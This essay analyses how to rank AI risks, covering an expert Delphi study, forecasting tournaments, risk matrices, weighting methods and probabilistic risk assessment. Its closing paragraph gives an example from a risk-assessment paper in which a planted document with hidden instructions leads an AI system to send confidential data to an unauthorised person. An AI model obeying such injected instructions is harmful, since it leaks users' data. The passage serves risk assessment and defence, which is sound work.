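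Competitive dynamics means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, the study's co-author Peter Slattery calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race causes deaths only if someone releases a system that kills people, so its score partly repeats those of other risks on the list.

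The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. These figures are not independent, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) notes that they should not be combined into one overall probability.

With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation. None of the 24 fell below 5%. Environmental harm and inequality were not among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but they joined this list because the experts expected practical measures to reduce them relatively little. One expert wrote that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the concentration of power hard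 to reverse by technical means. The environmental harm figure deserves particular caution because only 34 experts claimed expertise in it, the fewest for any risk.

The experts' estimated probability of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, more than for most other risks. The experts could have considered these dangers easier to reduce, or thought that useful measures were already under way. The estimates could also have fallen further because they started higher, since a probability of 21.5% has more room to fall than one of 11%. The researchers did not specify which measures they meant, so one expert may have imagined better testing and another a licensing system, and the drop doesn't show what any particular policy would achieve.

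### How much of the order is real?

The mean scores of the top five risks run from 3.44 to 3.49, which gives almost no support for ranking them against one another. An expert can produce a difference of 0.05 by moving five of the 100 points up one level.

The probabilities of catastrophe differ more. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the two standard errors are roughly 2.4 and 2.3 percentage points. If the two groups of raters were separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.4² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.3 points. The actual difference is 8.7 points, about 2.6 times as large, and chance would rarely produce that in a single comparison. The same calculation doesn't separate dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation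 from one another, so an office could reasonably treat these three as one group without ranking them.

The order also depends on whether the office mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes or cares about average harm. Misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with those of people, is not in the top five by mean severity. But its probability of catastrophe under business as usual is about 17%, higher than that of false information and roughly equal to that of competitive dynamics. Governance failure, at about 14%, also ranks above false information on this measure.

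A more serious problem is that experts rated severity only for risks in their own field. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Suppose cybersecurity specialists would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% for every risk, and discrimination specialists would put it at 10%. The results would then show cyberattacks as twice as likely as discrimination to cause a catastrophe, even though every expert considered the two equally likely to do so. The confidence intervals don't reveal this error, because they only show how much the average might change with a different selection of similar experts.

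Because Saeri and colleagues have published their data, other researchers could check whether the difference between cyberattacks and discrimination comes from having different panels rate them. They could compare the two risks using only the answers of people who rated both, and see whether the difference disappears. Many experts must have rated several of the same risks, since the expertise figures average more than eight fields per person. That average also suggests that some participants defined their own expertise generously.

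One question avoided the problem by letting every expert choose up to three top concerns from all 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%), and loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a common set of facts (also 21.6%). If every expert had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen about twice as often as that, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not include them.

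Overreliance on AI systems ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen risks outside their field that came easily to mind, or may have cared about something the severity scale does not capture. The second explanation is plausible because the description of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, which none of the ten kinds of harm covers directly.

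Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation rank high on every measure. They are among the five most severe risks and the five most common concerns, and they stay above 10% with pragmatic mitigations. This consistency is much stronger evidence for prioritising them than a lead of a few hundredths of a point.

### Are the probabilities too high?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Nobody can check this directly for AI catastrophes, but there is reason to suspect that the panel's estimates are too high. When researchers ask specialists and trained forecasters the same questions, the specialists usually give extreme outcomes higher probabilities.

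The best-known comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports both groups' median estimates for disasters from any cause by 2100. Experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and superforecasters 9%. For human extinction the figures were 6% and 1%, a proportionally larger gap.

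*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that experts put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Although the participants had four months to argue and incentives to share their best arguments, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. Another Delphi round would therefore probably not have closed the gap.

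Saeri and colleagues report that tournament estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Much of this difference comes from how the two studies defined a catastrophe. In the tournament, it meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, it meant any of one million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy.

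The financial threshold for a catastrophe could by itself explain many of the high estimates. A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year worldwide. The expert who commented on the cost of discrimination thought pragmatic measures would struggle to keep it below that amount. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some existing harms, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. They did not ask for marginal risk, which is the harm AI adds to what would happen anyway. An expert who counts all AI-assisted cybercrime will therefore reach $100 billion much sooner than one who counts only crimes that would not have happened without AI.

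The averaging method also matters, because Saeri and colleagues report means while the tournament figures are medians. If eight experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and two put it at 80%, the mean is 20% but the median is only 5%. The Delphi panel disagreed most about the worst outcomes, so a minority with very high estimates may have raised the published means considerably.

Saeri and colleagues reply that generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They describe their probabilities as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies, and say the figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. This is a loose standard, since a panel estimate of 20% would meet it even if the true probability were 2%. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Its threshold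 for deaths is far lower than the one in their own definition, and its threshold for financial loss is higher.

The researchers also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many established risk frameworks, citing American dam safety guidelines. But a regulator can't treat the 10% figure as both a rough summary of opinion and proof that a limit has been passed. The estimates are a good reason to investigate the highest-ranked risks in detail, which is a weaker conclusion than the researchers draw.

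The superforecasters' lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate. By 2025, researchers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. The superforecasters were less accurate on AI progress. They had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. The superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

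Forecasters who were accurate in the short term did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so their accuracy doesn't show whose estimates of catastrophic risk are right. The median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's. This supports consulting a panel, although the Delphi study combined its answers using the mean rather than the median.

### Where other rankings agree

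People can agree on which risks to prioritize even when they disagree about how likely those risks are. In the tournament, experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, but both groups made AI a priority for additional resources.

Superforecasters ranked AI and nuclear risks differently depending on how severe the outcome was. They considered a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as one caused by AI (4% against 2.13%), but they put the risk of extinction from AI at roughly ten times the risk from nuclear weapons. A regulator who asks experts for "the greatest risk" without specifying a level of harm may therefore get different answers from the same people.

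The Delphi ranking partly matches the lists that red-line campaigners have drawn up. Weapons and cyberattacks rank near the top and also appear in the Beijing statement, the Athens report and the subjects that emerged from the Global Call's workshops. But none of those lists separately prohibits companies or governments from using AI to concentrate power, or from racing to release it, even though the Delphi panel placed both in its top five. These two risks are hard to prohibit in a sentence, since almost any successful company gains power and almost any competitor hurries. Competition law or a treaty may be a better response to some severe risks than a red line.

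### Who is vulnerable, and who has to act?

The Delphi experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for addressing it. AI users and affected members of the public had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but the public's median responsibility rating was 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors", such as governments, regulators and standards bodies, received 4 or 5 for responsibility on most risks. The experts rated companies that provide computing power and data among the least vulnerable groups and gave them comparatively low ratings for responsibility.

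This gap is normal in safety regulation. Airline passengers are vulnerable to crashes, but manufacturers and regulators have to prevent them. Aviation has mandatory standards and liability rules that make those responsible bear some of the cost of failure. Saeri and colleagues argue that comparable rules for AI are new or missing. A developer that spends more on safety may fall behind its competitors, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

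The experts agreed most about the groups they considered most vulnerable. They reached the study's standard of consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They disagreed about who was responsible. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that users should answer for how they use it, because a manufacturer held liable for every stabbing would make only blunt knives. Another thought cloud providers were highly responsible for discrimination, because many developers switch on the provider's bias detection and trust it to work.

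More data would not settle that argument, because it is partly about what each group owes to others. The rating also combined an actor's duty to respond, its ability to respond, and how much of the harm it causes. A government and a developer can both score 5 for different reasons, so a regulator would need to separate these reasons before assigning tasks.

The experts also rated 14 economic sectors and judged information, finance and national security the most exposed. Their reasons included fraud and attacks on AI systems for finance, and disinformation and loss of privacy for the information sector, which includes publishing and telecommunications. A bank supervisor could therefore use the sector ratings to set its own priorities, even though fraud is not among the five most severe risks overall.

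The people the experts considered most vulnerable took part in the ranking only if they were also specialists. Asking the public to estimate the probabilities would probably not make the estimates more accurate, since a sample of educated members of the public did much worse in the forecasting tournament than either the experts or the superforecasters. But people don't need forecasting skill to say whether losing privacy is worse than losing money, or which harms they would accept for cheaper services. A survey using the same 24 descriptions could collect those preferences separately, so a regulator could see where the public's ranking differs from the experts' because of values and where it differs because of beliefs about what will happen.

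## Can deaths, money and lost rights be compared on one scale?

To rank 24 risks, the Delphi researchers needed a single scale that could cover a death, a bankruptcy and a rigged election. Comparing deaths, financial losses and lost rights on that scale requires judgements about what matters more, even though its definitions for deaths and money look like plain measurements.

### What the levels equate

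The Delphi scale also has definitions for less tangible kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Unequal treatment | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Minor | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | Institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
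| 4 Severe | Apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a society-wide loss of privacy |
| 5 Catastrophic | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

A leak of 1.1 million customer records is therefore rated "severe", the same level as apartheid or several hundred thousand deaths. Election interference is rated "minor", the same level as a $20,000 theft.

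The dollar amount equated with each death also varies between severity levels. If every casualty is a death, the lower limit of "substantial" equates one death with $1 million. The upper limit of "severe" equates a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 each, and the lower limit of "catastrophic" equates each death with $100,000. The researchers do not propose any of these rates, which follow from where they drew the boundaries.

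Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms are hard to compare. They ask how many deaths equal the systematic suppression of voters, but give no number. They also suggest that authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might rank with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

That change could overturn part of their ranking. Under business as usual, the panel gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophe and power centralisation 18%. Suppose every weapons catastrophe means a million deaths and every power centralisation catastrophe means lock-in. If the two outcomes are equally bad, weapons are the slightly greater risk. If lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths, power centralisation has an expected harm equal to 18 million deaths, against 210,000 for weapons.

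The experts may also have interpreted the scale differently. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some focused on money because it is easy to count, and that people who gave the same rating may have imagined different disasters. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, since "severe" ends at $10 billion. No column covers harm to AI systems, so the researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column when rating AI welfare, which many found difficult. The researchers therefore left AI welfare out of the paper's charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgment that the subject is unimportant.

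Six experts thought aloud as they tested the scale before the survey, and the researchers adjusted the thresholds in response. Saeri and colleagues think agreeing on equivalent levels would take a separate Delphi study. Such a study could show what people consider equally bad, but it could not establish a correct answer, so its result would depend on whom the researchers asked.

### Averaging the levels

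Even with perfectly matched levels, the mean score would be a problem because it multiplies each level's number by its probability, which treats every step between levels as the same size. The levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks level 4 as worse than level 3 but doesn't define how much worse.

In an invented example, risk A is certain to cause level 3 harm, so its mean level is 3.0. Risk B has an 80% chance of level 2, a 10% chance of level 3 and a 10% chance of level 5, so its mean level is 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.4. If levels 2, 3 and 5 stand for losses of $100,000, $10 million and $100 billion, which fit the Delphi definitions, A's expected loss is $10 million and B's is about $10 billion, almost all of it from the 10% chance of level 5. Ranking by mean level therefore puts A above B, even though B's expected loss is about a thousand times larger.

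The reversal happens because each financial level covers sums about 100 times those of the level below. The numbers 1 to 5 therefore work like logarithms, and averaging them is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the losses, which is $10 million for A and about $630,000 for B. A geometric mean is a fair guide to a typical outcome but a poor one for an office that has to pay for the worst outcome.

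In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) use only the order of severity levels, not the distances between them. They argue that numerical severity scores for AI incidents are often arbitrary, and that people who label the same incident disagree. Their measure adapts the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to describe how each kind of harm is spread over the levels. When they applied it to a public collection of AI incidents, political and physical harms ranked highest.

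Changing the severity ordering or adding errors to the labels left the order stable. The comparison with an older measure, the Criticality Index, is weaker evidence because, as the paper notes, each measure is a linear transformation of the other on ranked data, so the two must agree. No formula can determine from ranks alone whether one disaster outweighs a thousand smaller incidents.

An analyst can safely compare two risks on an ordinal scale by working out, for each level, the probability of harm at least that bad. If one risk has the higher probability at every level, it is worse, however far apart the levels are. This test can't rank A and B, because A is more likely to reach level 3 (100% against 20%) and B is more likely to reach level 5 (10% against zero). To rank them, somebody has to judge how much worse level 5 is than level 3.

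### Risk matrices

Many offices use a risk matrix instead of averages. This is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a colour or a label such as "low", "medium" or "high". Organisations use matrices for terrorism, road building and climate change, but Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little research on whether matrices improve decisions and showed mathematically how they can make decisions worse.

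A two-by-two risk matrix shows the difficulty. Suppose an office counts probability as high above 50% and damage as high above $500 million. It labels a risk "low" if neither is high, "medium" if one is, and "high" if both are.

| Invented risk | Probability | Damage | Expected harm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | 40% | $400 million | $160 million | Low |
| Faulty benefits software | 60% | $100 million | $60 million | Medium |
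| Attack on a port | 10% | $900 million | $90 million | Medium |
| Theft of company secrets | 55% | $550 million | $303 million | High |
| Attacks on banks | 95% | $950 million | $903 million | High |

Fraud has a larger expected harm than either "medium" risk but gets the lowest label. The two "high" risks share a label although one has three times the expected harm of the other. Cox calls this loss of detail range compression. He found that the labels in typical matrices correctly and unambiguously order fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

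Actual matrices have more cells, but the cells are still wide. In one version of the UK's National Risk Register, a single likelihood band ran from 5% to 25%. Cox also found a reversal with hazards rated under an American military standard. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells the case, which involved leaking fuel. People also make errors when they fill in a matrix. A review of oil-industry papers in JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, lists "centering bias", a tendency to avoid the extreme categories.

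Risk matrices do worst when the more likely harms tend to be the smaller ones. Cox showed that their labels can then be worse than labels assigned at random. AI risks often follow this pattern. For example, biased screening software is common, while an AI-assisted pandemic would be rare but much more harmful.

Cox also worked out how a matrix can be coloured if its ranking is to agree at least roughly with the underlying numbers. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the result for project managers. If the likelihood scale starts at zero, no cell in the lowest likelihood band may be red, however severe the harm, because each of those cells includes risks with a probability so close to zero that their expected harm is smaller than that of some risks in green cells. An office that colours the cell for rare catastrophes red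 therefore breaks Cox's rule.

Cox tests a matrix against expected harm, but an office may have a good reason to depart from that measure. It may care more about one loss of $900 million than about nine losses of $100 million, and a red cell can express that preference. Readers can't tell, though, whether a red cell reflects a deliberate preference or just where somebody happened to draw the lines. An office that already has figures such as 40% and $400 million would do better to publish them, multiply them, and state separately how much extra weight it gives to disasters.

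### How categories change the order

A ranking also depends on how finely the risks are divided, even when the underlying harms are the same. Suppose cyberattacks have an expected harm of $90 million, fraud $60 million and disinformation $50 million, so cyberattacks rank first. If the office splits cyberattacks into attacks on hospitals, power and banks, at $30 million each, fraud ranks first and the three kinds of attack tie for last. If it keeps cyberattacks whole but merges fraud and disinformation into "deception", deception ranks first, at $110 million.

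The same effect could occur in the Delphi results. Saeri and colleagues concede that the category of weapons and cyberattacks runs from state weapons programmes to lone attackers with ordinary AI tools. If its 21% chance of catastrophe were split among three independent, equally likely parts, each would have a probability of about 7.6%, because 1 − (1 − 0.076)³ ≈ 0.21. Eighteen of the 24 risks scored at least 10%, so all three parts would join the six that scored lower. Merging competitive dynamics (16.6%) with governance failure (about 14%) would give roughly 28% if the two were independent, more than any risk on the list. They probably aren't independent, because a race between developers makes regulation harder, so the combined figure would be lower.

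Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University faced this problem when they designed a method for ranking health and safety risks. *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (Morgan, Florig and colleagues, 2000) concludes that defining the risk categories requires value choices, which can substantially affect the result. It advises most organisations to start by grouping risks by the events that set off a harm, or by what enters the environment, then to try several other groupings and borrow from each. Grouping is one of many such choices in designing a project. Konisky compared the health rankings from a series of American projects on environmental priorities and found that differences in project design greatly affected the order.

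An AI office could make each category about as broad as one programme of work, so that each item in the ranking is something it can fund. It could also divide the risks into categories in two different ways, rank them under each, and rely mainly on the risks that stay near the top in both. An agency that wants a larger budget has an incentive to define the categories for its own subject broadly.

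### Weighing one criterion against another

Multi-criteria decision analysis scores different kinds of harm separately and combines them only at the last step. Analysts choose criteria, such as deaths and unfair decisions, and score each risk from 0 to 100 on each one. They give each criterion a weight, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add the results. The value judgement is in the weights, which everybody can see.

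In a hypothetical example, an office compares two risks over one year. It expects AI-assisted attacks on hospitals to kill 40 people. It expects faulty software to wrongly refuse disability benefits to 16,000 people, ten of whom will die from lack of care. The office scores deaths and wrongful refusals as separate criteria, with 50 deaths scoring 100 on the first and 20,000 refusals scoring 100 on the second.

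| Risk | Score for deaths | Score for refusals | Total if deaths weigh ⅔ | Total if deaths weigh ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital attacks | 80 | 0 | 53 | 40 |
| Benefits software | 20 | 80 | 40 | 50 |

Hospital attacks are the greater risk if deaths carry two-thirds of the weight, but the benefits software is the greater risk if the weights are equal. The order changes when deaths carry 4/7 of the weight (about 57%), and two reasonable officials could easily choose weights on either side of that figure.

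A weight can be interpreted only together with the range it covers. If the office stretched its scale for deaths to 500 and kept the two-thirds weight, the hospital attacks' score for deaths would drop from 80 to 8. The software would then have the higher weighted score, 28 to 5, even though nobody had changed their mind about the value of a life. The claim that "deaths matter twice as much as refusals" is therefore incomplete without the number of each being compared.

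Swing weighting avoids this mistake by asking people to compare specific changes. Participants imagine a year with the worst result on every criterion, here 50 deaths and 20,000 wrongful refusals. They choose the criterion they would most like to move from worst to best, give that swing 100 points, and score the other swing relative to it. If someone gives 100 points to preventing the 50 deaths and 50 to preventing the 20,000 refusals, the weights are ⅔ and ⅓. These scores also imply that 50 deaths are as bad as 40,000 refusals, or 800 refusals for each death.

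People can challenge a stated rate, which is the main advantage over relying on a panel's feeling that hospital attacks are worse. But many people have never considered such a question and may give a different answer next week. The method also leaves open whose weights to use. Hospital patients and benefit claimants would probably choose different weights, and an average may suit neither group. Adding the criteria together assumes that how much each one matters doesn't depend on the others. This fails if, for example, a wrongful refusal matters more when it leads to a death.

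### The Carnegie Mellon method

One way to test a set of weights is to compare the ranking it produces with the one the same people reach by thinking the risks over. The Carnegie Mellon team built this check into its procedure. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, had found that most earlier rankings described risks inconsistently and that nobody had tested whether the results were valid or repeatable.

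In their method, researchers first define the categories and choose the attributes that matter, such as expected deaths, how well scientists understand the risk, and how much control people have over it. They describe each risk on a summary sheet in the same format. Participants study the sheets and rank the risks by overall judgement, which the researchers call the holistic procedure. Participants also weight the attributes, and a formula turns those weights into a second ranking. They compare the two rankings, discuss the risks in a group, agree on a group ranking, and may revise their own.

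*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial in which 218 risk managers ranked 22 health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. The holistic and calculated rankings were fairly consistent with each other, for individuals and for groups, and participants were highly satisfied with the process. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about how important the attributes were. This can happen when one risk is worse than another on nearly every attribute, because almost any weights will then rank it higher.

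Consistency and agreement were both lower for some risks that the researchers call high-variance. They describe the results as generally good and conclude that such rankings are useful information for a public decision, but they don't conclude that the rankings should settle it.

Later trials had similar results. In China, five groups of eight or nine people ranked ten environmental hazards, according to EfD's *Risk Ranking* (2010). *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* reports that the two procedures again gave consistent results and that agreement grew during the exercise. The researchers found no cultural difference from the American groups that substantially affected the method, though about 40 participants are too few to rule one out. *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* applied the method to a mixture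 of accidents, disasters and terrorist attacks, and also found adequate agreement.

Agreement among participants doesn't prove that a ranking is right. They all read the same sheets, so an error on a sheet would bias all their rankings in the same direction. Organisers can use statistics for school accidents, but they have none for a loss of control over AI, so participants would mostly be ranking the organisers' own estimates.

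A rank order also doesn't show how far apart the risks are. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security compared terrorism, smuggling, and the spread of diseases and pests across the country's borders. The order alone could not show which threats stood out from the rest, so the department added a step in which participants rated how many times greater one risk was than another.

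### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose the members of a panel have discussed the risks and still disagree. They could vote. Three members rank three risks as follows:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | Cyberattacks | Discrimination | Fraud |
| Middle | Discrimination | Fraud | Cyberattacks |
| Least bad | Fraud | Cyberattacks | Discrimination |

Ana and Chloe put cyberattacks above discrimination, Ana and Ben put discrimination above fraud, and Ben and Chloe put fraud above cyberattacks. These two-to-one majorities form a circle, so majority voting doesn't identify a worst risk. If the panel votes between two of the risks and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. The chair can therefore choose the panel's top priority by choosing the order of the votes.

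The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not just a fault of majority voting. His theorem concerns methods that turn several people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking without circles. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of rankings that people might submit.
- If everybody ranks one option above another, the group does too.
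- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Practical methods usually drop the third condition. In a points system, each member might give two points to the worst risk, one to the next and none to the last. Suppose three members rank cyberattacks first, discrimination second and fraud third, while two others rank discrimination first, fraud second and cyberattacks third. Discrimination wins with 7 points to 6 for cyberattacks. If the office then removes fraud from the list because another agency is dealing with it, cyberattacks beat discrimination by three votes to two, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either risk. Deciding which risks go on the list can thus affect a vote as well as a calculated total.

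Arrow's theorem rules out a ranking method that is guaranteed to work in every case. It doesn't show that group rankings are meaningless, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. Many panels will agree enough to have no circle, and a panel that finds one can accurately report a three-way tie. The theorem also covers only rankings. If members estimate how much worse one risk is than another, a panel can add or average those estimates without breaking Arrow's conditions in the same way. The Delphi panel did something similar when it gave probabilities. But one member's "twice as bad" then has to mean the same as another's, which brings back the problem of a common scale.

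### Should rights be on the scale at all?

All these methods assume that, with enough care, people can weigh a wrongful refusal or a loss of privacy against other harms. Many lawyers and philosophers disagree. Some say that no common unit exists for the comparison. Others say that the comparison would be wrong even if a unit did exist, because a right limits what others may do to a person for the sake of a better overall result.

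The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which suggests a calculation, but it applies this definition to fundamental rights. *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman) points out that EU rules on health and the environment deal with measurable physical threats, while violations of rights are hard to quantify. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) likewise traces the main difficulties of regulating AI by risk to the kind of risk involved. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026), the European Commission said when assessing the Act's likely effects that the impact on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

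Gasiola and colleagues still think some measurement is possible, partly because courts already do it. In one case the EU's court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully sent to a third country. At that rate, a breach affecting 1,000 people would cost €400,000 and one affecting a million would cost €400 million. These amounts fit the Delphi scale's levels for privacy surprisingly well. But damages compensate people for a wrong without making it permissible, so a company can't buy the right to transfer people's data unlawfully by offering each of them €400.

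A stronger reply is that regulators trade rights against other goods whether or not they use numbers. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work but permits them for medical or safety reasons, so legislators must have judged that safety sometimes outweighs the intrusion. An inspectorate that spends its last million on hospital security likewise leaves some discrimination undetected. Defenders of rights can answer that running out of money is different from selling a right. A state with too few judges may have to let cases wait, but it may not sell verdicts to pay for more judges. This distinction is sound and limits what an office may do with a score, but it doesn't help the office decide which case to take first.

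The mildest remedy is to use separate scales. An office ranks threats to life only against other threats to life, and does the same for financial losses and for violations of rights. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that an ordinal scale is enough for rights, and that analysts could build one by observing which interests courts put first when two conflict. Separate scales avoid indefensible comparisons between kinds of harm, but someone still has to divide the budget among the three lists.

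A minimum standard goes further by setting a level of protection that no gain elsewhere can justify going below. Gasiola and colleagues see something close to this in the AI Act, which they read as taking a "severity-first" approach. The regulator first looks at how badly a system could interfere with rights, and considers probability only afterwards, if at all. This keeps a very grave violation from being treated as negligible because it is unlikely. Gasiola and colleagues also warn against letting developers choose the method of assessing risk, since a company would tend to pick one that classified its own product as low-risk.

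Severity-first ranking gives too little weight to small harms that add up. Gasiola and colleagues observe that one social media post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, while thousands could do real damage, so the severity depends on whether the regulator assesses a single post or a year of use. Strict priority for rights also becomes extreme under uncertainty. Almost any system has some chance of violating somebody's rights, so an office that always put rights first would have to spend its whole budget on reducing that chance and nothing on fraud. The rule also would not settle the choice between hospital attacks and benefits software, because the right to life is itself a fundamental right.

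The remaining option is to report a profile, which lists the harms of each risk side by side and gives no total. A profile can include facts that have no natural place in a sum. Gardoni and Murphy (2013), in *A Scale of Risk*, argue that the gravity of a risk depends on its source as well as its probability and consequences, so a harm that someone culpably creates ranks above an equal harm that nobody is to blame for. A profile of the two invented risks might look like this:

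| | Hospital attacks | Benefits software |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in a year | 40 | 10 |
| People wrongly refused | 0 | 16,000 |
| Who causes the harm | Criminals | The government's own agency |
| Remedy for survivors | Further treatment, sometimes too late | Appeal and back payment, if they know of the error |

If one risk is worse in every row of the profile, it ranks first. Here neither is, and an official who receives only the table may decide by instinct and never explain why. An office can guard against this by publishing the rate at which the order changes. Hospital attacks cause 30 more deaths and the software causes 16,000 more wrongful refusals, so putting the software first on those figures alone means treating about 533 refusals as at least as bad as one death. A minister who accepts such comparisons only has to judge whether the right rate is above or below 533. A minister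 who rejects them can still put the software first, arguing that a government should stop wronging its own citizens before it protects them from others, and Parliament can then debate that reason.

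## How are risks estimated and added into a total?

The comparison of hospital attacks with benefits software used invented figures, such as 40 expected deaths a year. For the software, an office could get a real figure by checking a sample of past refusals. For an attack that is rare or has never happened, the office needs a risk model, which sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimates each one. This helps because someone who can't say how likely a hospital shutdown is may still know how often intruders get past a login page.

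### Event trees and fault trees

Suppose an attack on a hospital's network does damage only if the attackers get in, stay hidden and then shut down the service. Without help from AI, they get in on 30% of attempts. Once inside, they stay hidden half the time, and when they do, they shut down the service 20% of the time. All figures for this attack, here and below, are invented.

An event tree starts from the attempt and follows each branch forwards to an outcome:

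| Outcome of one attempt | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers fail to get in | 0.7 | 70% |
| They get in, but defenders detect them | 0.3 × 0.5 | 15% |
| They stay hidden, but fail to shut down the service | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 12% |
| They shut down the service | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 3% |

If attackers make 20 attempts a year, each attempt has a 3% chance of causing a shutdown, and each shutdown costs $50 million, the expected harm is 20 × 0.03 × $50 million = $30 million a year.

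In a fault tree, the analyst instead starts from the shutdown and works back to what must go wrong to cause it. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, such as the three steps of the attack, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins alternatives. Suppose attackers can get in with a stolen password (20%) or through a software flaw (12.5%). If the two routes are independent, both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, which leaves the 30% chance of entry. The tree also shows how much a repair would reduce the risk. Closing the password route would cut the chance of entry to 12.5% and the expected harm to $12.5 million a year.

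Probabilistic risk assessment combines trees like these with estimates of frequency and damage. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. The method works best when engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. Making that list is much harder for a language model, because people can use it for almost anything.

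### A report card for an AI system

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from a system's properties because engineers can't divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers. The paper sorts these properties into capabilities, such as planning; domain knowledge, such as knowledge of software flaws; affordances, meaning the tools and access the system has; and impact domains, meaning the people, institutions or ecosystems it could harm.

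An assessor takes one property at a time and asks what harm would become possible if it rose to its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. A system can cause harm by doing something dangerous well or by doing its job badly, so the assessor looks for both. The assessor then writes a scenario and traces it step by step, either forwards from the property or backwards from the harm. In one example, an AI system can add outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system retrieves it while handling a routine question and then sends confidential data to someone not authorized to see it.

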